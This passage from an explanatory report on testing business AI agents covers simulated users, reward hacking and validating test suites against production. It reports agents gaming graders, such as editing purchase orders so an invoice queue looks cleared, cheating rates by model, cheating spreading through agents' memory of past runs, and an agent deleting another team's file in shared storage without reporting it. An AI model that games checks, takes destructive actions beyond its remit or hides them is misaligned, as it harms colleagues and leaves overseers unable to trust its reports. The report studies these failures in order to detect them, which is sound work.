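Telling a simulator to act more like a person can make it less realistic overall. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt using their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some behaviours became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

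The study is limited as evidence about real customers because its participants were playing a role and it had only three human conversations per task. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people on τ-bench.

Simulated business systems can be too easy as well. A test copy of the invoice system might respond instantly and never lock a record that a clerk is editing. The company can compare the delays, error messages and missing fields in its production logs with those in its test runs, then change the test system to reproduce any that occur only in production.

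### Passing without doing the work

Suppose a company asks an agent to clear a queue of invoices that don't match their purchase orders, and the grader checks only that the queue is empty. The agent could pass by editing the orders to match the invoices. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means satisfying a check in a way that defeats its purpose.

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The results give the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker with others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

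| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A check that measured only free space would have passed the run.

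Small differences between models mean little, because the estimates are imprecise. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst of them, also had the highest overall score on Salesforce's CRM-Agent-Bench. That is a reason for a buyer to look at how an agent passed as well as how often, though it doesn't show that Gemini cheated on CRM-Agent-Bench, since that benchmark checks the final records and forbidden actions.

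Cheating can account for a large part of a score. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) found that 41.5% of attempts at a set of security exercises passed, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so only 26.1% of attempts were honest solutions.

Cheating can also spread through an agent's records of earlier work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments in which agents could see their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. A company whose agent learns from past runs should therefore delete cheating runs from its memory instead of just labelling them as rejected.

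The basic check is to read a random sample of passed runs. A clerk asks of each run whether the agent looked at the records it needed, whether it used anything unavailable in real work, and whether the company would accept the same behaviour from an employee. If 5% of passed runs involve cheating, reading 20 gives a 64% chance of finding at least one, and reading 59 gives a 95% chance.

A language model can help search more runs for cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used one to review the full record of each run and tested the model against examples of cheating that people had found. Because the model can miss cases, the institute treats the results as minimum estimates. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every successful cheat that its tool detected.

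### Testing the suite against production

The best evidence that a suite is useful would be results that predict what happens in the business. The company can begin by comparing test results with real outcomes for each type of invoice. Suppose the agent passes all 25 test cases over the limit. Clerks then recheck 50 real invoices of this type without seeing the agent's decisions and find that it handled only 40 correctly. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03 by Fisher's exact test), so the test cases are probably too easy or too tidy. The ten errors are good candidates for new test cases.

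The company can also compare releases to see whether versions with higher suite scores made fewer mistakes in production. This checks the suite's predictive validity against real work instead of another set of test tasks, but gathering enough evidence takes a long time. With five releases, even if the two rankings differ only by one swap between neighbours, the correlation is 0.9 and the p-value is 0.08.

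Versions that fail the suite usually never reach production, so the company sees production outcomes only for versions with similar, high scores. A useful suite may then appear to predict very little. A shadow deployment of some rejected versions would give a wider range of scores to compare with outcomes.

Very little evidence of this kind has been published. The maintenance competition compared visible test tasks with hidden ones, and the people in Zhou and colleagues' study were only playing customers. For now, each company has to check for itself whether a higher score on its suite leads to fewer mistakes in its work.
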